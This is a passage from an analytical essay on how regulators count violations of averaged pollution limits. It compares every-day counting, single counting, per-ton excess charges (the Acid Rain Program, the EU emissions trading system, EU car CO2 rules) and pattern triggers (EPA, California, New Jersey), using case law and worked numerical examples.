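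The clause does not make the count fair in every case. EPA's *A refiner elects to meet a RFG specification via the "averaging" method*, a question and answer from July 1994, is about a refiner of reformulated gasoline, a type of petrol with its own quality standards. The refiner's running average just meets the standard two-thirds of the way through the averaging period, but its petrol is worse in the last third and the average for the whole period fails. EPA answered that the refiner is liable for every day of the period, including the first two-thirds. For a 90-day period, the maximum penalty is therefore $2.25 million, rather than the $750,000 that would apply if only the last 30 days counted.

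EPA justified this by noting that a refiner decides at the start of each period whether to meet a standard in every gallon or on average, and can't switch partway through. EPA had considered letting refiners choose batch by batch, but rejected the idea because it feared that the petrol sold across the country would then exceed the intended levels.

This choice provides the bargain that Duhe could not find in 1986. A refiner that does not want to risk a penalty for the whole period can choose the per-gallon standard. A factory with a discharge permit usually has no such choice, because its permit sets both a daily and a monthly limit. The fuel rules are therefore a better precedent for averaged limits that firms choose than for those that regulators impose.

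The current fuel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1090.1710 Penalties* as it stood in July 2026, still counts every day of the compliance period as a day of violation when a firm breaches an average standard. For a breach of a per-gallon standard, it counts each day that the bad fuel remains anywhere in the distribution system, and presumes 25 such days unless EPA or the firm shows that the number was higher or lower.

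Drafters could use the same device for averages. They could presume that a breached monthly average counts for every day of the month, but let the plant reduce the count by proving that its readings were above the average limit on fewer days. Plant A's count would stay at thirty and Plant B's would fall to one. Plants would then have a reason to take daily readings, which Hill Petroleum lacked. But B's reading on its one high day might have been enormous, so the regulator would still need a daily maximum.

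### Allegheny Ludlum's benchmark

The Clean Water Act had no clause like the one for fuel when Allegheny Ludlum, a steelmaker in western Pennsylvania, appealed a penalty of $8,244,670. The trial judge had counted every day of a month as a violation if the firm exceeded the monthly average. Allegheny objected that in May and September 1991 a single upset had pushed the average of four samples over the limit, although the other three were within it.

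Becker (2004), in *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation*, thought the reasoning in Gwaltney's case incomplete. A plant that greatly exceeds its monthly average limit has probably also broken its daily limit several times, and will pay separately for those breaches. The monthly limit is needed mainly for plants that rarely exceed the daily maximum but discharge too much over the month. Becker doubted that the maximum penalty for such a plant should be thirty times the maximum for even the worst breach of a daily limit.

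Winter's comparison, between a month just under the daily limit and a month just over it, supported the opposite conclusion. Both comparisons are fair, and together they show that a ceiling based on days isn't enough on its own, because one high enough for the plant at 19.9 is far too high for Plant B.

Becker did not think the Act's wording, history or purpose settled the question, and he was fairly sure that nobody in Congress had ever considered it. He therefore kept Gwaltney's count as the legal maximum and told trial judges how to choose a figure below it. They should first consider how far penalties for daily breaches have already punished the month's conduct. They should then compare the breach of the average with a breach of a daily limit, and go above $25,000 only if breaching the average was as blameworthy as a daily breach that would deserve that full amount.

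(Becker's wording is loose here. He wrote of a "daily penalty of more than $25,000", which the Act already forbids for one violation. But he introduced the ruling as giving judges discretion over how many days to charge for a breached average, and $25,000 for the month as a whole fits that better.)

On this reading, Plants A and B would each pay at most $25,000, since a 5% excess of an ordinary pollutant is less serious than the worst daily breach. The plant at 19.9 could pay much more, because it put almost twice its allowance into the river and has no daily breaches to pay for. A plant that discharged 21 every day would already face up to $750,000 for thirty daily breaches, so a judge might add little or nothing for the average. Becker's test therefore keeps penalties for small breaches as low as single counting would, but allows higher penalties for large ones.

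Becker's test also reverses Kravitch's method of starting at the maximum, because a judge needs a reason to go above $25,000. That seems better when the maximum depends on the fiction that a breached average is a violation on every day it covers, although it makes penalties harder to predict. Becker admitted that judges would sometimes struggle to compare a short, intense discharge with a long, moderate one.

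Counting a breached monthly average as a violation on every day of the month can also magnify a laboratory error. In this case, Allegheny claimed that a contaminated chemical had made its zinc readings too high, and Becker held that it could use this as a defence because the penalty was for an unlawful discharge, not a faulty report. Suppose a plant with a monthly average limit of 10 takes four samples in a 30-day month, each with a true value of 9.5, and the laboratory misreads one as 12. The reported average is 10.125, so one bad reading produces thirty days of violation.

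Becker remarked that EPA had helped cause the difficulty by writing monthly limits under a statute that sets penalties by the day. He urged Congress to amend the Act, or EPA to issue a regulation after public comment, and had the court's clerk send the opinion to both. The fuel clause, by then more than a decade old, had settled how to count violations in one sentence.

### Idle days and accidents

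Becker's court had already limited the counting of every day in a 1993 case against Texaco. As Becker explained that decision, a breached average leads to penalties only for the days on which the plant operated. Monsanto's Bridgeport plant closed for two weeks each summer. If it had exceeded an average limit in a 31-day month that included the whole closure, it would have had 17 days of violation under the Texaco rule.

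The rule is easy to apply because a plant's own records show when it was running, but it doesn't excuse days on which the plant ran and complied. It did not help Allegheny, whose witness had testified that its facilities typically operated all day, every day of the year, and it would not help Plant B either.

Congress made a different allowance for accidents in 1987. If a "single operational upset" causes a plant to exceed its limits for more than one pollutant at the same time, the court must treat the breaches as a single violation. Judge Nygaard considered this clause in *Public Interest Research Group of New Jersey, Inc. v. Powell Duffryn* (1990, reported in the Environmental Law Reporter). A storage terminal at Bayonne, New Jersey, had violated its permit 386 times, and its owner argued that the court should count one violation whenever one discharge broke several limits.

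Nygaard rejected this reading and adopted EPA's definition, under which an upset is an exceptional incident that causes temporary, unintentional and unknowing breaches at a plant that generally complies. A burst tank or a violent storm might qualify, but inadequate treatment equipment does not. Powell Duffryn had gone years without building the treatment plant a court had ordered, and Nygaard thought it disingenuous to describe six years of violations as an upset.

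The clause covers breaches involving several pollutants, whereas every-day counting multiplies the days of violation. Suppose a tank bursts and pushes a plant over its monthly averages for three pollutants in a 30-day month. Counting each pollutant separately gives 90 days of violation and a ceiling of $2.25 million. If the clause merges the three breaches but does not reduce the number of days, the ceiling is still $750,000, compared with $25,000 if the merged breach is counted once. A plant that exceeds the average for only one pollutant, like B, seems to fall outside the clause, so after a genuine accident it could be worse off than its lawyers would expect.

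Nygaard also gave a reason to penalize a breached average separately from the one high reading behind it. Powell Duffryn's permit set a minimum number of samples but no maximum. After a high reading, the firm could have cleaned up its discharge and taken more samples, which might have brought the average back under the limit. Because it failed to do so, he reasoned, it deserved a penalty for breaching the average limit as well as the maximum limit.

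Whether a plant can make up for a high day depends on when in the month that day falls. If B's day at 18 is the 1st, B can make up the excess by holding its discharge to about 9.7 for the remaining 29 days. If the high day is the 30th, B has no time left. Neither counting rule distinguishes the two cases.

### Other units than the day

A legislature can count violations by units other than days. Under the U.S. Code, some breaches of the Clean Air Act's vehicle rules are a separate offence for each vehicle or engine. Disputes arise when the statute does not specify the unit, as in *Bittner v. United States* (2023), which concerned people who non-wilfully fail to file a proper annual report of their foreign bank accounts. The government wanted to count one violation per account, but the Supreme Court counted one per report, so someone with forty accounts and one defective report faces a single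 penalty.

The decision supports reading penalty clauses narrowly. It gives less support to VanArtsdalen's idea that a monthly report proves one violation, because Bittner's duty was to file a report, whereas a polluter's offence is the discharge. The Clean Water Act also sets its maximum penalty by the day, so a court applying it must decide how many days a breached average covers.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid, has tried a compromise. For standards based on averages, *Sanction Guidelines of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2014) generally counts one violation per measurement period, but if the period is longer than a month, each month counts as at least one violation. When NERC issued the guidelines, its maximum penalty in the United States was $1 million per day per violation.

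A breached annual average would therefore count as at least twelve violations, with a maximum penalty of at least $12 million. The maximum would be $1 million if the breach counted once and $365 million if it counted every day. NERC adopted monthly counting as an interim rule because it recognised that counting one violation per period might make the penalty for a serious breach too mild. It planned to revise its standards so that each would specify how often a firm could be counted as violating it.

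For example, a standard from that period (NERC, 2013) required each balancing authority, an operator that keeps supply and demand matched in its area, to keep its average control error within a set limit for at least 90% of the ten-minute periods in a calendar month. A 30-day month has 4,320 such periods, so an operator could exceed the limit in 432 of them without a violation. If it exceeded the limit in 433, the guidelines would generally count one violation, rather than one for each of the 433 periods or one for each of the 30 days.

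NERC can count this way because its maximum penalty for one violation is forty times the $25,000 at issue in Allegheny's case. It also grades breaches by severity. For a companion measure on which operators must score at least 100%, the 2013 document has four bands, from a score of 95% or more down to a score below 85%, and the band helps determine the starting range for a penalty under the guidelines. NERC can therefore impose a small or large penalty for a single violation without claiming to know on how many days it occurred.

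## Charging for the size of the excess instead of counting

NERC's severity bands tie a penalty partly to the size of a breach, while an excess charge depends on size alone. The regulator multiplies the amount over the limit by a fixed rate, so nobody has to decide how many violations took place.

In the three-plant example, Plant A exceeded its allowance for the month by 15 unit-days and Plant B by 2.2, while Plant C stayed under its own. A unit-day is one unit over the limit for one day, so if the limit is in kilograms a day, a unit-day is one kilogram. The table uses an illustrative rate of $10,000 per unit-day of excess.

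| Plant | Excess in unit-days | Excess charge | Ceiling, every-day counting | Ceiling, single counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10.5 every day | 15 | $150,000 | $750,000 | $25,000 |
| B: one day at 18, the rest at 9.8 | 2.2 | $22,000 | $750,000 | $25,000 |
| C: ten days at 21, the rest at 4 | 0 | Nothing | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 19.9 every day | 297 | $2,970,000 | $750,000 | $25,000 |

The charge is the amount owed, while the ceilings are maximum amounts, so only the proportions are comparable. A's bill is nearly seven times B's, whereas each counting rule gives the two plants the same ceiling. The charge also does not jump at the daily maximum. In Winter's comparison, a plant at 20.1 every day would owe $3.03 million, only 2% more than the plant at 19.9.

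A legislature can safely make a charge based on the size of the excess mandatory, since a small breach costs little. In Hill Petroleum's case, a fixed sum per gram of excess lead would have meant that Duhe did not have to choose between $10,000 and $900,000 a quarter.

A charge on the average can miss short peaks. Plant C owes nothing on its average, although it exceeded the daily maximum of 20 on ten days. If short peaks do harm, the regulator still needs the daily limit, enforced with either a penalty based on the number of breaches or a second excess charge. Under a second charge at the same rate, Plant C would owe $100,000 for exceeding the daily maximum by a total of 10 unit-days.

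The size of the excess is also only a rough guide to harm. A regulator can vary the rate by season, as Merhige did for Gwaltney's nitrogen, but only if it knows enough about the river.

### What a longer window does to the charge

Every-day counting multiplies the maximum penalty by the number of days in the averaging window, an effect that an excess charge removes. At the illustrative rate, a plant that exceeds an annual average limit by a single unit-day owes an excess charge of $10,000, whereas every-day counting would allow a penalty of up to $9.125 million.

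The length of the averaging window still affects the penalty, because months below the limit can offset months above it within the same window. Suppose a plant's averages over three 30-day months are 13, 9 and 9, against a limit of 10. With monthly windows, it has 90 unit-days of excess in the first month and owes $900,000. With a single 90-day window, the two later months cancel 60 of those unit-days and it owes $300,000. Under every-day counting, the longer window instead raises the maximum penalty in this example from $750,000 to $2.25 million.

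With fixed windows, if the limit and the rate stay the same, merging several windows into one can lower an excess charge or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A firm facing an excess charge therefore has an incentive to ask for a longer window.

Rolling windows again count the same excess repeatedly. Plant B's one high day puts 30 successive windows over the limit by 2.2 unit-days each. If B were charged for every window, it would pay for 66 unit-days, or $660,000, when its real excess cost $22,000. A rolling limit would need a rule that charges for each unit of excess only once.

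### Acid rain and the price of a ton

The US Acid Rain Program, which covers power stations that burn fossil fuels, has charged for excess emissions by the ton since the 1990s. A station must hold an allowance, a tradable permit, for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits in a year. Certain coal-fired boilers must also keep their nitrogen oxides below an annual average rate. EPA's *40 CFR Part 77* (2015), which reproduces the programme's penalty rules as they stood in July 2000, sets the charge at $2,000 per excess ton in 1990 prices, and the owner must pay without waiting for a demand. EPA raised the charge for inflation to $5,053 a ton for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026.

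The nitrogen oxide limit is an averaged limit on a rate, in pounds of pollutant per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel. Before anyone can charge by the ton, the excess rate has to become a weight. The calculation, using the quantities that eCFR lists, is:

excess tons = (actual average rate − limit) × heat input ÷ 2,000

The 2,000 converts pounds to US tons. Suppose a boiler has a limit of 0.45, averages 0.46 over the year and burns fuel containing 20 million of these heat units. Its excess is 100 tons, and at the 2026 rate it owes $520,000. At an average of 0.60, it would owe $7.8 million. Counting every day as a violation, at $25,000 a day, would make the maximum penalty $9.125 million in both cases. The method should work for any limit on a rate, provided someone has also measured how much activity the rate applies to.

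If the limit changes during the year, the owner calculates each part of the year separately and treats any negative result as zero, so low emissions under one limit can't offset an excess under another. But the rules do allow offsetting between boilers. An owner may enter several boilers in an approved averaging plan, and they all comply if their combined average, weighted by heat input, is no higher than it would have been with each boiler at its own limit. For example, suppose two boilers of the same size have limits of 0.45, and one runs at 0.50 and the other at 0.38. Outside a plan, the owner would owe $2.6 million for the first boiler's 500 excess tons. In a plan, the two average 0.44 and the owner owes nothing. In return, the owner is liable for a violation at any boiler in the plan.

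For sulphur dioxide, the station must give up allowances equal to its excess as well as pay the charge. If its account is empty, EPA takes the allowances as they arrive. Under the United States Code's *§7651m. Enforcement* (2011), each excess ton is a separate violation, and paying the automatic charge does not protect the owner from further penalties. A station 100 tons over in 2026 would owe $520,000 and 100 allowances. At $25,000 for each violation, it could face another $2.5 million even if each ton counted as a violation for only one day.

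The programme does count days when they measure an actual delay. Under the July 2000 rules, a station had 60 days after the end of the year to propose how it would offset its excess, and each day late was a separate violation.

### Why the missing allowances stay owed

Firms that know the rate may treat the charge as a fee. If removing a unit-day of pollution costs a plant $15,000 and the charge is $10,000, the plant saves money by polluting. Regulators can raise the rate above the cost of compliance, but they rarely know that cost for every firm, and it changes. The duty to give up allowances works even when regulators don't know this cost.

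The EU Emissions Trading System combines a charge for excess emissions with a duty to surrender allowances. It limits total emissions over a year, which is equivalent to limiting the daily average, since 365 tonnes a year is an average of one tonne a day. Under the system's directive, as amended by March 2024 (European Union, 2024), a firm must surrender enough allowances by 30 September to cover its emissions in the previous year. It pays €100 for each tonne it fails to cover and must still surrender the missing allowances the following year. The charge rises with European consumer prices. Governments must also publish the firm's name.

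Suppose an allowance costs €80 today. If we ignore interest, a firm that defaults on a tonne saves €80 now, then pays €100 plus whatever an allowance costs next year. It loses money even if allowances become worthless. Defaulting could save money only if the price were above €100 and the firm expected it to fall by more than €100 within the year.

Without the surrender duty, the charge would cap the price of allowances. Once they cost more than €100, every firm would do better to pay the penalty, and total emissions could rise without limit. The duty prevents this by taking the missing tonnes out of a later year's supply. It is weaker against a firm that goes bankrupt before making up the shortfall. The charge was only €40 when the system began, from 2005 to 2007, but the surrender duty applied then too.

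### Cars, and a longer window as relief

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) sets carbon dioxide standards for new cars and vans. The standards apply to the average of a maker's registered vehicles, so one car may emit far more than the target if others emit less. The European Commission (2025) gives the charge as €95 for each gram per kilometre over the target, multiplied by the number of new vehicles. The United Kingdom's version of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) uses the same formula with £86.

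A maker that registers a million cars and exceeds its carbon dioxide target by 6 grams per kilometre owes €570 million, or €95 per gram for each car. It owes no extra reductions afterwards, so the rate alone has to make compliance cheaper than paying. The rate is fairly high. If a car travels 200,000 kilometres in its life, an extra gram per kilometre adds 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the charge works out to €475 a tonne.

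In 2025 the EU gave carmakers relief without changing the rate or the targets. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1214* (2025) assesses each carmaker on its average over 2025 to 2027 as a whole, weighted by the number of vehicles it registers each year. The change took effect on 9 July 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Additional flexibility as regards the calculation of manufacturers' compliance* (2025).

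Suppose a maker registers a million cars a year against a target of 94 grams, and its averages for 2025, 2026 and 2027 are 100, 94 and 88 grams. If each year were judged separately, it would owe €570 million for 2025 and get nothing back for 2027. Its average over the three years is 94 grams, so it would owe nothing if they were judged together.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, estimates in *An amendment to the CO2 standards for new passenger cars and vans* (2025) that cars registered from 2025 to 2029 will emit an additional 26 to 51 million tonnes of CO2 over their lifetimes, even though makers have to balance each extra gram with a saving. That is about as much as Denmark or Greece emits in a year. On a path the ICCT considers realistic, the average new car emits 5.6 grams per kilometre more in 2025 and 2.6 more in 2026 than it would have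 under the old rule.

This is probably because makers would have beaten the target by 2027 anyway. The target stays flat from 2025 to 2029 and then tightens sharply in 2030, so makers have to sell more electric cars in the years before. Yearly windows gave them no credit for these early reductions. A three-year window lets them use the reductions, which they were already planning, to cancel an excess in 2025. The amount of extra carbon dioxide depends on what makers would otherwise have done, which is why ICCT's range is so wide.

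The argument for relief was that carmakers needed more time. ICCT found that in January 2025 they were missing their targets by about 10 grams on average, which would have meant a penalty of €950 a car if the gap had lasted all year. It also judged that they were on track to close the gap and that some, including BMW, already had. The amendment's preamble refers only to "a request from stakeholders" and describes the flexibility as a one-off.

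Lawmakers may go on to ease the targets themselves. In November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee backed an 87.5% cut in CO2 emissions from new cars in 2035, as Leroy reported in *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (2026). Existing rules require a 100% cut, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*. The draft would also count each small electric car made in the EU as 1.4 vehicles, which would lower a maker's average further. The committee approved the draft by 48 votes to 30, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December, before negotiations with governments.

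Credits can have the same effect as a longer averaging window. The Brussels Times' *EU relaxes heavy-duty vehicles' CO2 limits while holding firm on 2030 targets* reports that in March 2026 EU governments eased the credit rules for makers of heavy lorries and some buses. Makers must cut emissions by 15% from 2025 and by 43% from 2030. Before the change, they earned credits only if they beat a straight line between those two targets, which is about 26% in 2027. Now, until 2029, they earn credits by beating their own annual targets. A maker that cuts emissions by 20% in 2027, against a target of 15%, would have earned no credits under the old rules but earns them under the new ones.

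Under United States fuel-economy standards, a maker whose fleet fell short owed a set sum for each tenth of a mile per gallon of shortfall, multiplied by the number of vehicles. In July 2025 Congress set that sum at zero and left the standards in force. Regulators can still measure a shortfall, but the maker owes nothing for it. Congress could also set the maximum daily amount of a counted penalty at zero. But if the maximum is low rather than zero, a court with discretion can compensate by setting the penalty closer to it, whereas a court cannot adjust an excess charge in this way.

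### Tons and days together

EPA's interstate trading programmes, which limit power-station pollution that drifts across state lines, combine a charge for the size of the excess with a count of every day. A plant without enough allowances must give up two for every excess ton. Each excess ton and each day of the control period is also a separate violation that can carry its own penalty.

Some of these programmes cover only the ozone season, the 153 days from May to September. If tons and days simply add up, a plant one ton over its allowances has 154 violations and a ceiling of $3.85 million at $25,000 each. A plant 100 tons over has 253 violations and a ceiling of $6.325 million. The second plant's excess is a hundred times as large, but its ceiling is less than twice as high, because the days swamp the tons. (The wording might also support counting every ton on every day, which would give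 the second plant 15,300 violations.)

Adding the days lets a court punish a deliberate breach severely even if the tonnage is small. It also brings back Plant B's problem and again relies on a judge's restraint. Since the allowance deduction already grows with the excess, a drafter could drop the days and keep an extra penalty for deliberate breaches. EPA has stayed one of the programmes, for nitrogen oxides in the ozone season, in response to court orders, and the stay continues until a new rule ends it.

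### Spain's bathing waters

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to choose between basing a penalty on the number of days and basing it on the size of the failure in *Commission v Spain* (case C-278/01), decided in November 2003. Many Spanish bathing waters failed the standards of a 1976 directive, and Spain had not fixed this after the Court ruled against it in 1998. The European Commission asked for €45,600 for each day the failure continued.

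The Court preferred a yearly penalty to a daily one because nobody could say on a given day whether Spain had complied. Officials assessed the waters by bathing season and reported annually, so a daily penalty might have kept running after the waters were clean, until the next results proved it.

The Court also tied the penalty to the percentage of the bathing areas concerned that still failed the standards. Spain would owe €624,150 a year for each 1% that failed, or about €12.5 million at 20% and €3.1 million at 5%. The Commission's proposed daily penalty came to €16.6 million a year and would have stayed there until every area passed.

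The case is not a direct precedent for fining a company, because the penalty was meant to make a government obey an earlier judgment. The scaling is also cruder than a charge per tonne, because a beach that narrowly failed counted the same as a filthy one. Even so, the Court did not have to treat an annual result as if it described each day of the year, the step that troubled VanArtsdalen and Duhe.

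### What the charge needs from measurement

Unlike a counting rule, which depends only on whether a plant exceeded its limit, an excess charge depends on how far the plant exceeded it, so sampling errors directly change the bill.

Suppose Plant B measures its discharge on four days of the month, picked at random. It has a 4 in 30 chance of sampling the day when it discharged 18. If it does, it reports an average of 11.85, an apparent excess of 55.5 unit-days, and owes $555,000 instead of $22,000. If it misses that day, it reports 9.8 and owes nothing. Over many such months its charge would average $74,000, more than three times the correct figure. The errors would cancel out if the regulator paid refunds for months that appeared to be under the limit, but it doesn't. Plant A, which discharges the same amount every day, would get an accurate bill from a single sample.

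Schemes that charge by the ton spend heavily on measurement. The Acid Rain Program relies on continuous monitors and hourly emission rates. In the EU system, verifiers check each firm's annual report, and a firm whose report hasn't been verified as satisfactory by 31 March can't transfer allowances until it has. A sewage works that samples weekly could move to daily sampling at modest cost, but some pollutants need slow laboratory tests. For those, a penalty based on the number of breaches may be fairer than a precise charge based on a poor estimate of the excess.

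Some failures involve no excess to charge for. When Smithfield failed to keep its monitoring records, there was no tonnage to multiply by a rate, so Smith counted days. Penalties for missing records matter more under an excess charge, because a plant that pays little for losing its readings can also hide the excess it would have to pay for.

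## Penalising patterns of breaches rather than single ones

A plant can run exactly as its regulator intended and still occasionally exceed its monthly average limit. Every-day counting, single counting and an excess charge can all lead to a penalty for that month. Under a pattern trigger, the operator might receive only a warning. The merit of a pattern trigger depends largely on how often well-run plants exceed the limit by chance.

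### How often a good plant fails

A permit writer who starts from a well-run plant's long-term average needs two more things to set a limit above it. One is a measure of how much the readings vary, usually the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The other is a decision about how often a good plant may fail. Pollution readings tend to cluster at low values with a few very high ones, so a common method assumes that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the permit writer accepts that a good plant will exceed its daily maximum on 1% of days and its monthly average limit in 5% of months, the two limits are:

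daily maximum = mean × exp(2.326σ − σ²/2), where σ² = ln(1 + CV²)

monthly average limit = mean × exp(1.645σₙ − σₙ²/2), where σₙ² = ln(1 + CV²/n)

Here n is the number of samples in a month. The variation shrinks as n grows because high and low readings offset each other. The numbers 2.326 and 1.645 are the points on a standard bell curve with 1% and 5% of the area to their right.

Suppose a plant averages 6.44 units a day over the long term, has a CV of 0.6 and takes four samples a month. The formulas give a daily maximum of about 20 and a monthly average limit of about 10, the same limits as in the three-plant example. Ordinary variation is therefore enough to explain why a daily maximum is so often about twice the monthly limit.

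This plant has a 5% chance of breaching its monthly limit in any month. If months are independent, its chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Over any six months, its chance of two or more breaches is 3.3%, and its chance of four or more is under 0.01%. One breach is therefore weak evidence of how well a plant runs, but four in six months are very hard to attribute to chance.

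These odds are for one fixed half-year, but the US triggers described below apply to any six consecutive months. A calendar year contains seven such periods, and the chance that at least one of them includes two breaches is 8.7%. Over five years it is about 42%, so a trigger of two breaches of any size would eventually flag many plants that had done nothing wrong.

Breaches in nearby months are often linked, because cold weather or a worn pump can affect several months in a row. Suppose the plant breaches its limit in 5% of months overall, but the chance rises to 40% in the month after a breach. Its chance of at least one breach in a year falls from 46% to 33%, because the breaches come in clusters. Over six months, the chance of two or more breaches rises to 7.3%, and the chance of four or more rises to 0.8%, nearly a hundred times the earlier figure. Four breaches are still strong evidence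 that something is wrong, but they may all come from one fault.

The 5% also depends on how many samples the plant takes. If the same plant took thirty independent samples a month against the same limit of 10, its chance of a breach would fall almost to zero. A firm that fears chance breaches can protect itself by measuring more often, as Nygaard suggested Powell Duffryn should have done.

### EPA's test

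*Noncompliance and program reporting by the Director* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) sets out EPA's two-part trigger for patterns of breaches. A plant meets the first part if its monthly average is at least 1.4 times the limit in two months out of six. For a second group of pollutants, which includes cyanide, chlorine, most metals and most organic chemicals, 1.2 times the limit is enough. A plant meets the second part if it exceeds the limit by any amount in four months out of six. These counts are explicitly minimums in the wording reproduced by FindLaw (2025), which is "any two or more" and "any four or more" months.

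EPA looks at each pollutant and each outfall separately. According to EPA's slides on the test, *Effluent Exceedance Violations* (2024), the two large breaches must also involve the same monitoring location and the same type of limit. A plant with many limits therefore doesn't meet the test just because different pollutants exceed their limits in different months.

A plant that meets either part falls into "Category I", the more serious of two classes in EPA's quarterly public report. (EPA has also called this "significant noncompliance", as in its memo *Revision of NPDES Significant Noncompliance (SNC) Criteria*, which deals with limits other than monthly averages.) The violation appears in each quarterly report until the plant has corrected it.

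The classification does not set the penalty. A plant is liable for every breach, including the first, and officials decide what action to take based on the facts, the law and agency policy. They can also put a plant in Category I without the numerical test being met, for instance if it keeps violating its permit. EPA's trigger therefore mainly affects which plants get attention first. A court can still count every day of a single breached month as a violation.

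The table shows how well the test separates good plants from bad ones. The figures are for an ordinary pollutant with a monthly limit of 10, assuming independent months, four samples a month and a CV of 0.6. Except in the second column, the percentages are chances over one six-month period.

| Plant's long-term average | Breach in a given month | At least one breach | Two or more at 1.4 times the limit | Four or more of any size |
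|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.44, as the limit assumes | 5% | 26% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 9.02, or 40% higher | 31% | 89% | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 12.88, or twice as high | 76% | Over 99.9% | 65% | 85% |

EPA's test almost never catches the good plant, and it usually catches the one that discharges twice as much as it should. It is much slower to catch the middle plant, which has at most an 11% chance of triggering either part of the test in a given six months. That may be acceptable, since the middle plant still averages less than 10 over the long term. But if the regulator set the limit to make plants run as well as the best ones, this plant can fall well short for years before anyone treats it as a priority.

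A regulator that penalised plants for their first breach would instead penalise too many good ones. Within six months, it would penalise 89% of the middle plants and 26% of the good ones. Raising the trigger from one breach to four spares more good plants but misses more mediocre ones, because six monthly averages are too few to tell the two apart with much confidence.

### Counting failed samples

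A trigger can work better when it has more readings to use. The European Union's 1991 directive on urban waste water has a table of how many samples may fail in a year, and the 2024 recast keeps a similar table. A treatment works may fail one sample out of four, three out of 24, or 25 out of 365. The table does not apply to averages, because the samples measure discharge over a day, but it deals with the same problem of chance failures.

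The allowance roughly fits a works that fails 5% of the time. Such a works has about a 5% chance of exceeding the allowance if it samples every day, and a 1.4% chance if it takes four samples. The number of samples makes a larger difference for a works that fails 10% of the time, which has about a 97% chance of exceeding the allowance with daily samples but only a 5% chance with four. A small works can therefore fail twice as often as it should and still stay within the allowance nearly every year.

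A rule that permits some failures could also allow one enormous discharge. For the main measures of oxygen demand, the directive prevents this by requiring even failing samples to stay within double the limit during normal operation.

The US test for factories that discharge into public sewers is also based on the share of samples that fail, but it is far more lenient. Under HRSD's *Significant Non-Compliance Criteria* (2025), from a sewage authority in Virginia, a factory is in significant noncompliance if at least 66% of its measurements of a pollutant over six months exceed a limit by any amount. Sacramento State's glossary *Water and Wastewater Terms Beginning S* gives the other numerical test, which is whether at least 33% of the measurements reach the limit multiplied by a set factor, such as 1.4. A factory with 24 measurements could exceed its limit slightly in 15 of them without being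 in significant noncompliance under either test, so the 66% threshold is too high to be explained as an allowance for bad luck.

### California's fourth breach

Under California's rule, as reproduced in the California Legislature's bill *AB 1727* (2010), a firm that exceeds its limits, or commits certain other violations, four or more times in any six consecutive months must pay at least $3,000 for each violation after the first three. A "serious" breach, which is at least 40% over the limit for an ordinary pollutant or 20% for one in the second group, carries the same minimum penalty even if it is the firm's first.

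A Beverly Hills parking garage illustrates the rule. Its owner, Rodeo Owner Corp., pumped groundwater and storm water into Ballona Creek under a permit that limited biochemical oxygen demand to a monthly average of 20 milligrams per litre and a daily maximum of 30. The State Water Board's *Order WQ 2013-0055* (2013) lists 17 breaches in 2006 and 2007. Thirteen were serious and drew $39,000 in penalties. Three smaller ones drew $9,000 because each was at least the fourth breach in 180 days, and the remaining one drew no penalty.

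Serious breaches count towards the four, so the firm did not get three breaches without a penalty. By 24 April 2006 it had one serious breach and one smaller one, and it was charged only for the serious one. April's monthly average was its third breach, and also a serious one. On 16 May a daily reading 26% over the maximum was the fourth, so the firm owed $3,000 for it.

The board dated each breached monthly average to the last day of the month and counted it once. Rodeo breached its monthly limit in nine months, and the minimum penalty for those breaches was $27,000. Counting every day of those months would give 274 days of violation and, at the $25,000 a day used in earlier examples, a maximum penalty of $6.85 million. California's figure is a minimum, so the board can impose more, but it is so low that it offers little protection against a lenient regulator.

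The flat sum also doesn't depend on how bad a breach is once the trigger has been reached. In December 2006, Rodeo's monthly average was 21.3, only 7% over its limit, and the breach cost $3,000. A month earlier, its chlorine reading had been 239 times the limit, and the minimum penalty was also $3,000.

A more serious problem with California's count is that it adds together breaches that EPA would count separately. In Rodeo's case, the six breaches that made December's average penalisable included the chlorine reading and several breaches of daily limits. Suppose a plant has ten monthly limits and a 5% chance of breaching each one in any month, with each breach independent of the others. It would average three breaches every six months and have a 35% chance of four or more, compared with under 0.01% for a plant with one limit. Four breaches in six months may therefore be due to chance at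 a plant with many limits.

Rolling averages would make the problem worse if a regulator counted each failing average as a breach. If the first three of Plant B's 30 failing averages were exempt and the rest were penalised at $3,000 each, the plant would owe $81,000 for its one high day. A drafter writing a pattern trigger for a rolling limit therefore has to specify either that a new breach begins only after the average returns to compliance or that overlapping windows count as one breach.

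### New Jersey's count by month

New Jersey, which passed its own law on mandatory penalties in 1990, avoids much of this by counting months. Under the state's rules for its *Water Pollution Control Act*, a firm becomes a "significant noncomplier" if it commits a serious violation for the same pollutant at the same outfall in two months out of six, or if it exceeds the same monthly average limit by any amount in four months out of six. The thresholds for a serious violation are 20% for hazardous pollutants and 40% for others.

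Several high readings in one month therefore add only one month to the count, and a breach of the limit for nitrogen does not add to the count for chlorine. A firm also becomes a significant noncomplier if it fails to submit a complete monitoring report in two months out of six, so it can't avoid that status by withholding bad results.

Officials can use a stricter threshold in a particular case if they give specific reasons, such as possible harm to health, but they have less freedom to be lenient. For most violators, they can settle for as little as half the penalty, but never below any applicable minimum, and they can't waive the part that represents what the firm gained. California's $3,000 penalty isn't tied to what the firm saved.

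### Free breaches and shared causes

A firm that knows the trigger can plan its discharges to avoid it. Suppose that in every six months a plant discharges 19.9 units a day for one month, 13.9 for two and 10 for the other three, against a monthly limit of 10 for an ordinary pollutant. Only one month reaches 1.4 times the limit and only three exceed it, so the plant never triggers EPA's test, yet its average discharge is 12.95, nearly 30% above the limit. In California the minimum penalty would be $3,000 each half-year, for the one serious breach, while an excess charge at the rate in the earlier examples would be $5.31 million.

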